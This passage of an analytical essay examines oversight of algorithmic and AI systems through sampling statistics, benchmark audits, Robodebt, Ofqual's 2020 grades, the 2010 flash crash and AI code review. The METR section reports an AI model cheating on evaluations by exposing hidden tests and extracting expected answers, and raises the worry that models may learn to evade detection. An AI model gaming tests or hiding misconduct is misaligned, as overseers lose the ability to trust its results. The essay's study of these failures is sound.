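Green instead proposes institutional oversight in two stages. In the first, an agency must justify in writing its plan to use an algorithm. It must show that the use should not be banned outright, and consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency can leave most of the decision to the algorithm. In all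 other cases, people should decide alone unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm helps them.

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also test the two together. Green suggests starting with experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then testing the officials who would use the system. The agency would also need a plan for monitoring those officials after launch.

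In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification and may not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body approves. Green's model for local government is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. He suggests that state and federal agencies publish their proposals, accept comments and explain how they have responded to them.

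The Allegheny study complicates Green's argument. He mentions that the county's staff overrode many errors, but immediately cites another study in which wrong outputs made experts' judgements worse. He is right that one favourable case does not justify a general policy. However, De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that people may respond differently to a hypothetical call than to a real allegation of child abuse. Laboratory tests before launch could therefore lead to rejecting a check that would have worked in practice, or approving one that would not.

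Green's proposal requires more evidence for using software with a human check than for letting people decide alone. When the evidence is unclear, people go on deciding alone, even if nobody has measured how often they are wrong. Green replies that agencies can improve their decisions in ways other than adopting an algorithm. That answers the objection that he would leave things as they are, but an agency still cannot tell whether a human check is an improvement unless it knows how well its staff decide without the software.

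## Assessing a whole system and controlling its quality

A caseworker who reviews one refusal at a time can miss a fault that runs through all of them. Suppose the rules on overtime are vague, so that either a payment or a refusal would be defensible in 2,000 files a year. The software refuses 70 per cent of these files in one town and 40 per cent in another, because it learned from the past decisions of caseworkers whose habits differed between the towns. A reviewer could open all 2,000 files and find nothing to correct. The difference appears only when somebody counts refusals by town, and somebody must then decide whether it is unfair.

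Totals can also look right when individual decisions are wrong. If the software wrongly refuses 100 households and wrongly pays 100 others, the agency still makes the right number of payments.

### Testing, monitoring, audit and appeal

Testing before use means running a system on cases with known answers before it affects anybody. The design is easiest to change at this stage, but the team can test only the kinds of case it has thought to collect. Monitoring in use means following the system's inputs, outputs and results over time. A supervisor who monitors refusals will notice if they triple in a week, but she will probably not notice a fault that has been there since launch, because it causes no change in the figures.

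In an audit, people who did not build the system examine it and its records. They can question the agency's definitions and aims as well as its error rate, although they often depend on the agency for access. In an appeal, an affected person asks for a decision to be reconsidered. That person can supply facts that no register contains, but people appeal only if they know that a decision has harmed them, and hardly anyone appeals against an overpayment.

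Counts of appeals can therefore mislead. If the software wrongly refuses 200 employees and half of them appeal, the agency receives 100 appeals. If it wrongly refuses 400 self-employed people and a tenth of them appeal, the agency receives 40. A manager who looked only at appeals would try to fix the errors affecting employees, even though twice as many self-employed people were wrongly refused.

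The EDPS considers oversight of a running system the most consequential kind, because an operator can still stop an output before it takes effect. This holds for a single decision, but when the fault lies in a rule, such as the agency's lower cut-off, a test before launch can prevent more harm than an operator who catches wrong refusals one by one.

### How much a sample can show

Suppose a reviewer decides n randomly chosen files afresh and finds no errors. The software may still make mistakes that the sample happened to miss. If its error rate is p, the chance that n random files contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

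(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If a sample of n items contains no errors, we can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 3/n.

If the reviewer finds no errors in the agency's monthly sample of 200 files, the error rate is probably below 1.5 per cent, which could still mean up to 600 wrong decisions a year among 40,000 applications. To show that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, the reviewer needs 3,000 files without an error. At 200 a month, that takes fifteen months, and by then the agency may have changed the software or the rules. If one of the 3,000 files contains an error, the reviewer can conclude only that the rate is probably below about 1 in 630.

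A group that makes up 1 per cent of applicants accounts for only about 30 of the 3,000 files. If all 30 are correct, the reviewer can rule out only error rates above roughly 10 per cent for that group. So the agency could truthfully report fewer than one error per 1,000 files overall even if the software got one in twelve of the group's applications wrong.

Enlarging the general sample would fix this slowly. The agency would need 300,000 files, or seven and a half years of applications, to include 3,000 from the group. It could sample the group directly, but only 400 of its members apply each year. If a reviewer checked all 400 and found no errors, the upper limit on the software's underlying error rate for the group would still be about 0.75 per cent. Someone would also have to suspect that the group matters before sampling it.

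The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. If she recognises only 60 per cent of them, the limit becomes 3/(0.6n), or 5/n, and 3,000 apparently clean files rule out only error rates above 1 in 600.

The files must also be a random sample. A reviewer who picks out odd-looking files will probably find more errors per hour, but she can't use those files to estimate how common errors are. An agency has reason to do both kinds of review, provided it keeps the results separate.

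### More paths than anyone can test

Random sampling checks only a program's outputs, not its internal workings. Symons and Horner (2014) argue in *Software Intensive Science* that this cannot fully characterise the errors in a program of ordinary length, because of the untested paths mentioned earlier.

Symons and Horner estimate that software contains about one yes-or-no branch in every ten lines. A 500-line program would therefore have about 50 branches and, if they are independent, 2⁵⁰ or about 10¹⁵ paths. A 1,000-line program would have about 10³⁰ paths, and testing one a second would take trillions of times the age of the universe. Symons and Horner estimate that the longest program anyone could test completely has about 300 lines, but most scientific programs have more than 50,000.

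In science without software, they say, researchers can usually estimate error from a sample of around 100. They doubt that this works for programs, because branches break the statistical assumptions behind it. A bridge that holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes will almost certainly hold 15, but a program that handles incomes of €1,000 and €2,000 correctly may still fail at exactly €1,250 if a programmer wrote "below" where the law has "at or below". They also calculate that the sample needed to describe the errors grows exponentially with the number of paths through the program.

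In their view, several obvious remedies fail. A second program could run the tests, but somebody would have to test that program too. Code that checks for errors adds new paths to test. Model checking, which compares a formal model with a list of logical requirements, helps only if the software matches the model, and showing that it does can take as long as testing every path.

In basis path testing, described in a guide by NIST (1996), the American standards institute, engineers test a set of independent paths instead of every combination of branches. For 50 yes-or-no branches in a row, 51 tests are enough to try each branch both ways, but they could miss a fault that affects only self-employed applicants who have moved house and received back pay.

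Symons and Horner are right that nobody can map all the errors in a large program, but their case against sampling is less convincing. The 3/n rule requires only that the reviewer choose files at random and recognise a wrong decision, so it works however many branches the program has. Most of the 10¹⁵ paths may never matter to any applicant. The agency would need the exponentially growing sample to describe the errors on every path, but it wants to know what share of its decisions are wrong.

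They do accept that people can certify software for particular conditions if the tests match those conditions. Outside those conditions, they say, we know nothing about how the software will behave. This hardly matters for a car's airbag controller at 300 miles an hour, but it matters a great deal for a pacemaker, where one untested path could disturb the patient's heartbeat. Designers therefore make a judgement about quality before any test and keep ordinary pacemaker software very simple.

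One of their own examples also suggests that error in large programs can be measured. Les Hatton examined about 15 scientific programs, each with at least 50,000 lines, and found that their results were reliable to one significant digit at most. He obtained this result without testing every path. A reactor whose coolant must stay between 500 and 525 degrees Fahrenheit could not safely use software that imprecise.

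### Trust without understanding

People cannot follow what a program does, partly because of the number of paths through it. Paul Humphreys called the general problem essential epistemic opacity. By his definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a process is essentially epistemically opaque to a person if that person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning the steps and facts that bear on whether its result deserves belief.

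This kind of opacity differs from secrecy because its definition refers to a person's nature. A court can order a company to publish a hidden scoring formula, but a calculation with billions of steps remains opaque even to someone with full access, because nobody could follow it all in a lifetime.

Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss reply that such difficulties are continuous with methodological problems scientists have long known, and do not fundamentally change the nature of inquiry. They have a point, since a physicist in a large experiment also relies on instruments and calculations she has not checked herself. Symons and Horner agree with Frigg and Reiss that much of what philosophers had written about computer models was not new, but they think branching software raises a new problem.

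Opacity is an old problem, and one old way of coping with it is to judge by results. Doctors had good reason to prescribe aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it worked, because they could see its effects. Similarly, an agency could reasonably trust a score that nobody can follow if 3,000 randomly selected decisions turned out to be right.

This justifies trust only in similar cases. If parliament changes the income rules, somebody has to understand enough to realise that last year's results may no longer apply. That person does not need to know every relevant element. A manager who knows that the software uses the most recent payroll record can predict trouble in January, after employers have paid Christmas bonuses, even if she does not understand the rest of the calculation. Humphreys's definition concerns knowing everything relevant, so a process can meet it even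 when people can understand the part they need.

### When the tests are wrong

All of this depends on somebody being able to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Code looks like an easy case, because another program can run it and test whether it works. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems for comparing AI models, checks answers this way. A model receives a description of a fault in a public software project and the code from before the repair. Its solution passes if it satisfies tests that the model has not seen.

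Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems before OpenAI chose the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Even so, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the problems it audited.

The audit covered 138 problems, or 27.6 per cent of the set. OpenAI chose them because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The percentages imply that 82 problems had serious faults:

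| Fault | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on details that the description omits | 49 | The tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentions |
| Tests check for work that the description does not request | 26 | The description covers one fault, but the tests cover three |
| Other | 7 | |

The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to the audited subset. The known faults affect 16.4 per cent of the whole benchmark, and OpenAI did not audit the problems outside that subset. Because it selected problems that a model had failed, it was likely to find tests that reject good solutions and unlikely to find tests that accept bad ones.

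If all 82 problems were impossible without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score 83.6 per cent. The best models' scores had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, so further improvements in skill could raise them only slightly.

Some models had been trained on the published problems and repairs. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the later software release that introduced it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro.

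It has since withdrawn that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents investigated them under the supervision of a researcher, who made the final judgement, and this review found 200 broken tasks. Software engineers, with five assigned to each task, found 249.

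The engineers and the agents disagreed most about tests that check too little. This was the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 per cent in the agents' review. The engineers formed their views before they saw the software's analysis, which makes those views more credible. But they reviewed only the flagged tasks, so the other 445 may contain more faults.

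OpenAI has an interest in these results because overly strict tests lower its own models' scores. However, the second audit also reported tests that check too little, which would raise those scores.

### What counts as success

Assessors can also disagree about whether a model has passed a sound test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this question in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

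GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it put code into its intermediate submissions that exposed information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under different rules for counting such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
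|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest because the figures treat cheating differently, although the model's behaviour was the same. An employer who wants honest work should count cheating as failure. Someone who wants to know whether the model could get round a security barrier might count some of it as success. Excluding the cheating attempts is less neutral than it seems, because it left METR without data for several of the most informative long tasks.

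METR does not regard any of these figures as robust. It relied instead on other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and could not fully automate AI research. This conclusion may well be right, but it rests more on METR's judgement than on the measurement METR set out to make.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that people had detected the model's misconduct, because this suggested they would also detect anything worse. It would be more worried if later models appeared to behave much better, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Undetected errors are also a problem for the 3/n rule. If a reviewer is known to recognise 60 per cent of errors, the estimate can be adjusted for those missed, but if the share is unknown and may be close to zero, finding no errors in a sample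 establishes very little.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information, and METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### The 2020 exam grades

A confidentiality agreement also caused a dispute over the grades English students received in summer 2020. Ministers had cancelled exams in March because of the coronavirus, and Ofqual, England's exam regulator, had to arrange grades without them. Schools submitted the grade each student would probably have achieved in each subject, and ranked the students.

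Ofqual did not use the teachers' grades unchanged, because they were too generous. Its *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) reports that they would have raised the share of A* grades at A level, the main school-leaving exam, from 7.7 to 13.9 per cent in one year.

Its model instead predicted how many students at each school would receive each grade in a subject, using the school's past results adjusted for the current students' earlier attainment. The ranking then determined who got which grade. Suppose the model predicted two A*s, four As and six Bs for a class of 20. The student in sixth place would get an A and the one in seventh a B, even if their teacher could hardly choose between them. For groups of fewer than 15, counting past students as well, the model gave more weight to the teachers' grades, so a student could do better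 because few people took her subject.

Ofqual tested candidate models in April and May on data from earlier years. When it tested its approach on 2019 results, predictions in 51 of 55 A-level subjects were within one grade of the actual result for more than 90 per cent of students. This standard is lenient, because a student who needs an A for a university place could lose it by receiving a B.

In the final results, 96.4 per cent of grades were within one grade of what the school had submitted. The other 3,600 in every 100,000 differed by two or more, and Ofqual could have identified these before releasing the results. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, which reviewed the grading across the UK, found that regulators had checked results mainly in aggregate, with little human review of individual ones, and had expected appeals to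 deal with any problems. The Office considers the concern about large differences predictable and thinks quality assurance should have covered such cases. Appeals were a poor substitute because decisions about students' futures depended on their grades from the day of release.

The EDPS says that the algorithm disproportionately affected disadvantaged students, but Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) found similar aggregate adjustments across groups. Changes at A and A* were larger for better-off students, while changes at lower grades were larger for disadvantaged students. These averages weaken the EDPS's claim, but an excellent student at a school with poor past results could still get a lower grade because of the results of students who had left years before.

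Outside statisticians had raised related problems early. In April, the Royal Statistical Society offered Ofqual help and recommended an expert advisory group rather than a purely internal process (*RSS alerts Ofqual to the statistical issues relating to exam grading*). Ofqual set up a group, but the society thought it had too few independent members and proposed two of its Fellows. In early August, the Royal Statistical Society (2020) warned again that rankings were uncertain, especially for students in the middle.

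Ashby and Witherspoon (2020), the society's president and a vice-president, say that Ofqual never officially answered their objections and that its non-disclosure agreement would have prevented the Fellows from commenting on the final model for some years. Ofqual (2020) replied that it had answered on 3 July, and Research Live's *Ofqual hits back at RSS A-level criticisms* quotes Ofqual's claim that the agreement covered only confidential information shared within the group. Both descriptions of the agreement could be partly right. If the rejected models were confidential, a Fellow might have been free to criticise the chosen one but not to explain which alternative was better.

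By 3 July, Ofqual had already tested its models and collected the schools' data. What outsiders could see and what Ofqual could still change moved in opposite directions:

| Period in 2020 | What outside statisticians could see | What Ofqual could still change |
|---|---|---|
| April and May | A consultation, but no detailed comparison of the models | The choice of model |
| June and July | A general description in words | Details of the model and individual results that looked wrong |
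| Results day in August | Technical documentation | Grades on appeal, or the decision to use the model at all |

Members of the advisory group could learn more than the public, but according to the EDPS they had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Ministers, rather than Ofqual, had set the main constraint by asking for a grade distribution similar to that of earlier years. Ashby and Witherspoon suggest that giving more weight to individual performance might have raised grades somewhat. Whether to accept higher grades in return for fewer unfair results was a question of values, and statistical advisers could describe that choice but not make it for the government.

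The regulators did not publish the method earlier because they were short of time, did not want to make students anxious, and feared that schools would adjust the grades they submitted. Ashby and Witherspoon accept that Ofqual could not have settled a detailed formula before it had the schools' data. But they argue that once the schools had submitted their data, nobody could have gamed the system, so Ofqual could have published alternative models with their advantages and disadvantages.

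Schools submitted their data in early June, so outsiders had about two months to examine the options while Ofqual could still act on what they found. A rule like Green's, which requires public justification before adoption, would have forced Ofqual to use that time. Instead, the argument took place after students had their results. All four UK countries then replaced their calculated grades with the ones schools had submitted, including, in England, the generous grades that Ofqual had designed its model to correct.

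## What changes when many systems depend on one another

Many decisions depend on several systems, which makes it harder to identify what to criticise than it was with the 2020 exam grades, where critics knew which model was responsible. Each organisation in the chain from an employer's payroll software to the credit bureau can test its own system and find nothing wrong, while households are still harmed by how the systems interact.

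### Errors that travel and errors that coincide

Suppose a case passes through ten systems in a row, and each system independently makes a mistake in 1 per cent of cases. The chance that a case gets through one system without an error is 0.99, so the chance that it picks up at least one error along the way is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096

That is about 9.6 per cent of cases, or some 3,800 of the benefits agency's 40,000 applications a year. The managers of each system can still truthfully say that it gets 99 per cent of cases right.

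Some of these errors do little or no harm, such as a misspelt street name when nobody posts a letter. Others do more harm as they spread. A wrong wage figure, for example, can make a family lose its supplement and then fall behind with the rent. Darapaneni and colleagues use the term "cross-layer cascade" for a failure that starts in one layer of a system and spreads through the connections to others. One of their examples is a poisoned document that leads an AI agent to take a harmful action.

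One organisation acting alone can reduce the share of affected cases only slightly. If one of the ten teams eliminated its errors, the share would fall from 9.6 to 8.6 per cent. If all ten teams halved their errors, the share would fall to 4.9 per cent, but somebody would need authority over all ten to arrange that.

The calculation assumes that the systems make their mistakes independently, which is often false when they share a source. If all ten read a person's wage from the same payroll record, and that record is wrong for 1 per cent of people, then only 1 per cent of cases contain an error. But all ten systems get those cases wrong together:

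| Where the errors come from | Cases with an error in at least one of ten systems | Cases that any two systems both get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Each system's own mistakes | 9.6% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Half from each system, half from a shared record | 5.4% | About 1 in 200 |
| A shared record only | 1% | 1 in 100 |

When systems share a record, fewer cases go wrong, but the errors are harder to find because people often detect mistakes by comparing one system with another. If the tax register and the rent register both copied a person's income from the employer, they will match even if the payroll clerk mistyped the figure, and a caseworker who sees the match will reasonably treat it as confirmation.

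The shared source can be the agency itself. Suppose the agency wrongly records a debt and a credit bureau copies the record. A year later, the agency's software checks the bureau and finds the same debt. An official who sees both records needs to know that one is a copy of the other. Abrahão, Cavassane and colleagues (2023), in *A simplicity bubble problem and zemblanity in digitally intermediated societies*, raise a similar concern about research, where results can return as input to the databases they came from.

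### Robodebt and the missing fortnights

Two systems can also produce an error when both hold correct records. Between 2015 and 2019, in a scheme known as Robodebt, Australia's Department of Human Services used tax data to look for people who had been overpaid social security. The tax office had records of what an employer had paid a person over the financial year, or over a shorter period if the employer had stated one, but benefits depended on what the person had earned in each fortnight. To get fortnightly earnings, the department's software divided the employer's figure evenly across the period it covered.

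Take a woman who earned A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the next 13, when she claimed benefits:

| | First 13 fortnights | Next 13 fortnights | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 each | A$0 | A$26,000 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 each | A$1,000 each | A$26,000 |

The yearly totals match, so a check on totals would find nothing wrong. But she now appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights for which she truthfully reported no earnings. If, for simplicity, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight, she would seem to have been overpaid A$400 in each of those fortnights, or A$5,200 in all. The scheme could add a 10 per cent penalty, which would bring the bill to A$5,720, although she owed nothing.

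Her situation was fairly common among people on benefits. An expert who reported on averaging to the royal commission, the public inquiry into the scheme, explains in The Conversation that the method assumes stable earnings throughout the year. Many people who don't work standard full-time hours have earnings that vary. Students are especially likely to be misjudged because the tax year and academic year do not coincide.

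For years before Robodebt, the department compared tax and benefit records but treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a post on a law blog, reproduces the commission's account of the old procedure. Each year, staff reviewed the roughly 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer checked each file and contacted the recipient. If that did not explain the difference, the officer required the employer to provide more specific payment details.

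Robodebt removed this officer's check from most cases. Officers had previously reviewed 20,000 files a year. At that rate, the 866,857 reviews the department planned for three past financial years would have taken about 43 years. From September 2016, the department sent out 20,000 notices a week.

Recipients were supposed to take over the check by going online and correcting the figures. This might have worked, since they knew more about their earnings than any official did. But in the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, while some of the debts went back five years. The commission also found that staff had deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online.

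Even a truthful reply could produce a false debt. The website asked people to confirm their employer and the amount they had earned, but did not warn them that the software would average that amount. The woman in the example would have confirmed A$26,000 because she had earned it. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts from averaged earnings against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those subject to the online process.

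CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes the commission's conclusion that automation, by removing the human element, was "a key factor in the harm it did". But the effect of a human in the loop depends on what that person can do, so the basic message that a lawyer draws in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, that there should have been one, is too general. In 2015 the department also ran a manual version of the scheme, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data to raise a debt if a person did not respond. An officer who follows that rule will produce the same false debts as the software, but more slowly. Under the old procedure, officers could prevent these debts by asking employers for details that neither the tax office nor the department had on record.

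People had also noticed the legal problem before the launch. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, a separate department, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled Department of Social Services officers while they were preparing the proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme. It found that four other people referred to the Commission had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was operating lawfully, and it continued for more than two years after that.

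### Five seconds in May 2010

Robodebt ran for years, so people had time to object, but on 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and began to recover within minutes. Staff of the CFTC, which regulates American futures markets, and the SEC, which regulates share markets, investigated the plunge together. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects what they published.

A fund manager had set a program to sell E-Mini futures, worth about $4 billion according to Drum (2010). The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells within very short periods, absorbed the first sales for about nine minutes. They then sold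 aggressively for three minutes, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster.

If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If the fast traders then passed contracts among themselves until the volume reached 20,000 a minute, it would sell 1,800, even though nobody new wanted to buy. High volume is usually a sign that a market can absorb a large sale. That afternoon, some of the volume came from firms trying to get rid of contracts they had just bought, and the program had no way to separate those trades from the rest.

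FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 in the afternoon. Fundamental sellers, who trade to change their long-term holdings, sold about 80,000 net, while fundamental buyers bought only about 50,000. High-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth for about a minute and a half because there were too few fundamental buyers.

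At 2:45:28, a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange called Stop Logic automatically suspended trading in E-Minis for five seconds. Trading resumed at 2:45:33 and prices stabilised, according to the official report, quoted by Drum. Slides from a joint meeting of the regulators, published by the SEC (2010), also show the rebound starting at the pause.

The five-second pause was too short for people to confer. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), says it let market participants enter, change or cancel orders. Programs probably did much of this. The most important human judgement had come earlier, when people at the exchange decided what would trigger a pause and how long it would last. They were over the loop, and the software applied their decision faster than a supervisor could have acted.

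One recovery is not proof that the pause caused it. But the fund's program kept selling until 2:51, while the market was rising, so the market began to recover without anyone switching the program off. This makes it more plausible that interrupting the interaction between the programs was enough, even though each program had been following its own rules.

The pause applied only to futures on one exchange, so it could not protect the shares, which traded on many. FOW dates a second liquidity crisis, a shortage of willing buyers or sellers, to 2:45 as well. CME Group later called for share markets to abolish placeholder orders at absurd prices, which could let a valuable share sell for a penny.

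According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the regulators' advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but warned that it could be too short if major news broke. Traders would then need time to find out what had happened before they could sensibly change their orders.

### Twice the code, the same reviewers

People can also run out of attention in work that moves at an ordinary office pace, if there is enough of it. Programmers usually submit changes as pull requests, which a colleague reviews before the changes become part of the program. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a target of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within twelve months.

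*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers there and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, when it labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and continued to grow with use. Developers chose when to start, so the study cannot establish exactly how much of the increase AI caused. That uncertainty matters less for the effect on reviewers, who had to deal with the extra pull requests whatever their cause.

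Each reviewer's load doubled, and the additional pull requests were larger. Suppose a reviewer used to spend five hours a week on 20 pull requests, or 15 minutes each. With 40 to review in the same five hours, she has seven and a half minutes for each. If each is also a fifth larger, she has about six minutes for the amount of code that used to get 15. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment.

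He and colleagues found no rise in the rate at which developers reversed changes or fixed them after completion. This is good evidence that quality did not collapse, but weaker evidence that the loss of human review did no harm. Developers can correct only the faults they notice, and a poor design may cause trouble years later. If the rate stays the same while the number of changes doubles, the number of reversals also doubles. Review also teaches colleagues how the program works, and a count of reversals does not measure how much of that knowledge the company lost.

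The study covers only one company, a favourable one that set no limits on its developers' use of AI tools and encouraged them to experiment. The pattern is less clear in public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no detectable AI use. The median gap between these and pull requests with detectable AI use was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. A few very productive people may therefore account for much of the gap.

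The review rate was far lower, under 30 per cent, for "fleet operators", roughly people who run many coding agents at once. But only about half of this group's pull requests received a human review in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, so some of the difference reflects how these people already worked.

Many companies respond to the overload by having AI review the code as well. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports on interviews with 24 developers who had heavy review loads and a survey of others. Developers thought AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up, perhaps because overloaded teams are the most likely to adopt it. One company, StrongDM, has abandoned human review and instructs its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

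Automated review can find faults that a tired person would miss. But if the same model writes and reviews the code, or if the two models were trained on similar material, both steps may miss the same faults. Their agreement is then weaker evidence than it seems, as when two registers show the same wage because both copied it from one source.

Agents also produce material for one another that no person has asked to see. In August 2026, METR reported that about 1,200 AI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files during an incident the previous month. A person reading one a minute would need more than 150 working days to finish them.

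### Why oversight is hard to place

Adding reviewers helps little if nobody knows where to put them. Leonelli's *Locating Ethics in Data Science* describes three obstacles to deciding where oversight belongs.

Nobody can predict how people will use data. Researchers share it partly in the hope that others will find uses the researchers had not imagined, which makes it hard to specify the risks in advance. The reasoning is also distributed: hundreds of people with different skills and aims may decide how to calibrate an instrument, format its results or interpret them, often without knowing one another. So there is no standard stage at which the ethically important decisions occur.

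The remaining obstacle is path-dependence, in which early choices restrict later ones. Biological databases can store genetic sequences more easily than photographs or written descriptions of an organism, which gives researchers a reason to study molecular mechanisms and pay less attention to the environment in which those mechanisms operate. The choice of format may have seemed purely technical to the people who made it. People who later retrieve data through several databases usually cannot reconstruct such choices, and often have no interest in doing so.

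Leonelli uses the case of a family in Kansas to illustrate how much damage a small decision can do. Investigators trace people through IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections to the internet. A service provider had marked the family's house as the default location for any unidentified IP address in the United States, so law enforcement agencies looking for scammers and identity thieves constantly harassed the family.

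"Somewhere in the United States" had become a street address, much as "A$26,000 in a year" became A$1,000 a fortnight. The person who chose the default location may have only wanted to avoid an empty field. Police would have been right to ask how precise the location was, but they may not have known that a default existed. If other companies had copied the data, correcting the provider's own table would not have solved the problem.

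Leonelli proposes checkpoints for oversight along the data's journey, for example when people standardise a format, set up a database, label a dataset or decide what to publish. Her model is the British system for overseeing research on animals, in which a national committee sets broad principles, inspectors with medical training discuss individual projects with the researchers, and university boards follow the work day to day. She prefers this to a uniform checklist, which she thinks has turned ethics in clinical trials into box-ticking. The aim is a "chain of custody" in which everyone who handles the data takes responsibility for some of the consequences.

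This would probably catch some bad defaults, but as she herself points out, uses are unpredictable, and a committee that meets when somebody labels a dataset cannot assess a use nobody has thought of yet. Inspectors also know which laboratories keep animals, whereas nobody has a list of everyone who has copied a table of locations.

Data therefore need another check when they reach a new user. The supplier knows what the data mean but may not know how the recipient intends to use them, and the recipient may not know what the data mean. The interface, where one system's output becomes another's input, is an insertion point because a person there can compare the data's meaning with their intended use. In Robodebt, somebody at the interface between the tax office and the department could have asked whether a yearly total was evidence of fortnightly income.

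### What people can do at the joins

Provenance can preserve the meaning of data as it passes between systems if it is precise enough for software to use. If the tax register labels the A$26,000 "total for 12 months, timing unknown", the benefits software can reject any figure that covers more than a fortnight until an officer obtains a breakdown. In the Kansas case, the label would be "country only". Provenance can also show the caseworker that her two matching registers have the same source. For AI agents, Darapaneni and colleagues propose a record of every handoff from one agent to another.

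Such records also help when somebody corrects a mistake. If a wrong wage goes to four systems and each sends it to four more, there are 20 copies besides the original. Without a list of recipients, the correction may reach none of them.

However, a label cannot help if people ignore it. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that the agencies document their assumptions and data sources when they develop such measures. This would make a bad assumption easier to challenge, but some officials already knew about the problem with averaging. Detailed records also take time to read, so it makes sense to let software check the labels and refer only mismatches to a person.

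Somebody must then have the authority to act on a mismatch, because both sides of an interface can correctly claim that their own system works, as the tax office could when it supplied accurate totals. A named owner would be responsible for what happens to the data between the two systems, and would need the power to stop the transfer. Committees are a poor substitute for such an owner. The tax office and the department already had a consultative forum, a data management forum and written agreements, and the Robodebt Royal Commission wanted all of them reviewed. It also recommended legal advice on the end-to-end exchange of data.

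An owner can often find a systematic fault by following a few cases from start to finish. If one debt in five were false, the chance that 20 randomly chosen debts would all be genuine would be about 1.2 per cent (0.8²⁰). An official who obtained the payslips behind 20 Robodebt notices would therefore very likely have found a fault on that scale. The department instead launched the full online scheme without properly evaluating its pilot.

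Assigning an owner to every interface can take a lot of work when there are many. Ten systems in a row have nine interfaces, but if every system exchanges data with every other, ten systems have 45 and 20 have 190. An organisation should first assign owners to the interfaces where a unit, time period or definition changes, or where the recipient can take away someone's money or liberty.

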